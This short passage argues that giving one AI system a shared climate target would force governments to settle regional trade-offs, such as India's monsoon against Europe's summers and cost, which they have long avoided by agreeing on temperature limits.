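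If governments ever gave one AI system a shared climate target, they would again have to negotiate a common goal, but this one would be harder to agree on. They would have to decide how much a drier monsoon in India counts against a cooler summer in Europe, and how much either counts against cost. Governments have avoided that question for more than thirty years, and so many of them accepted the temperature limits partly because doing so didn't require an answer.
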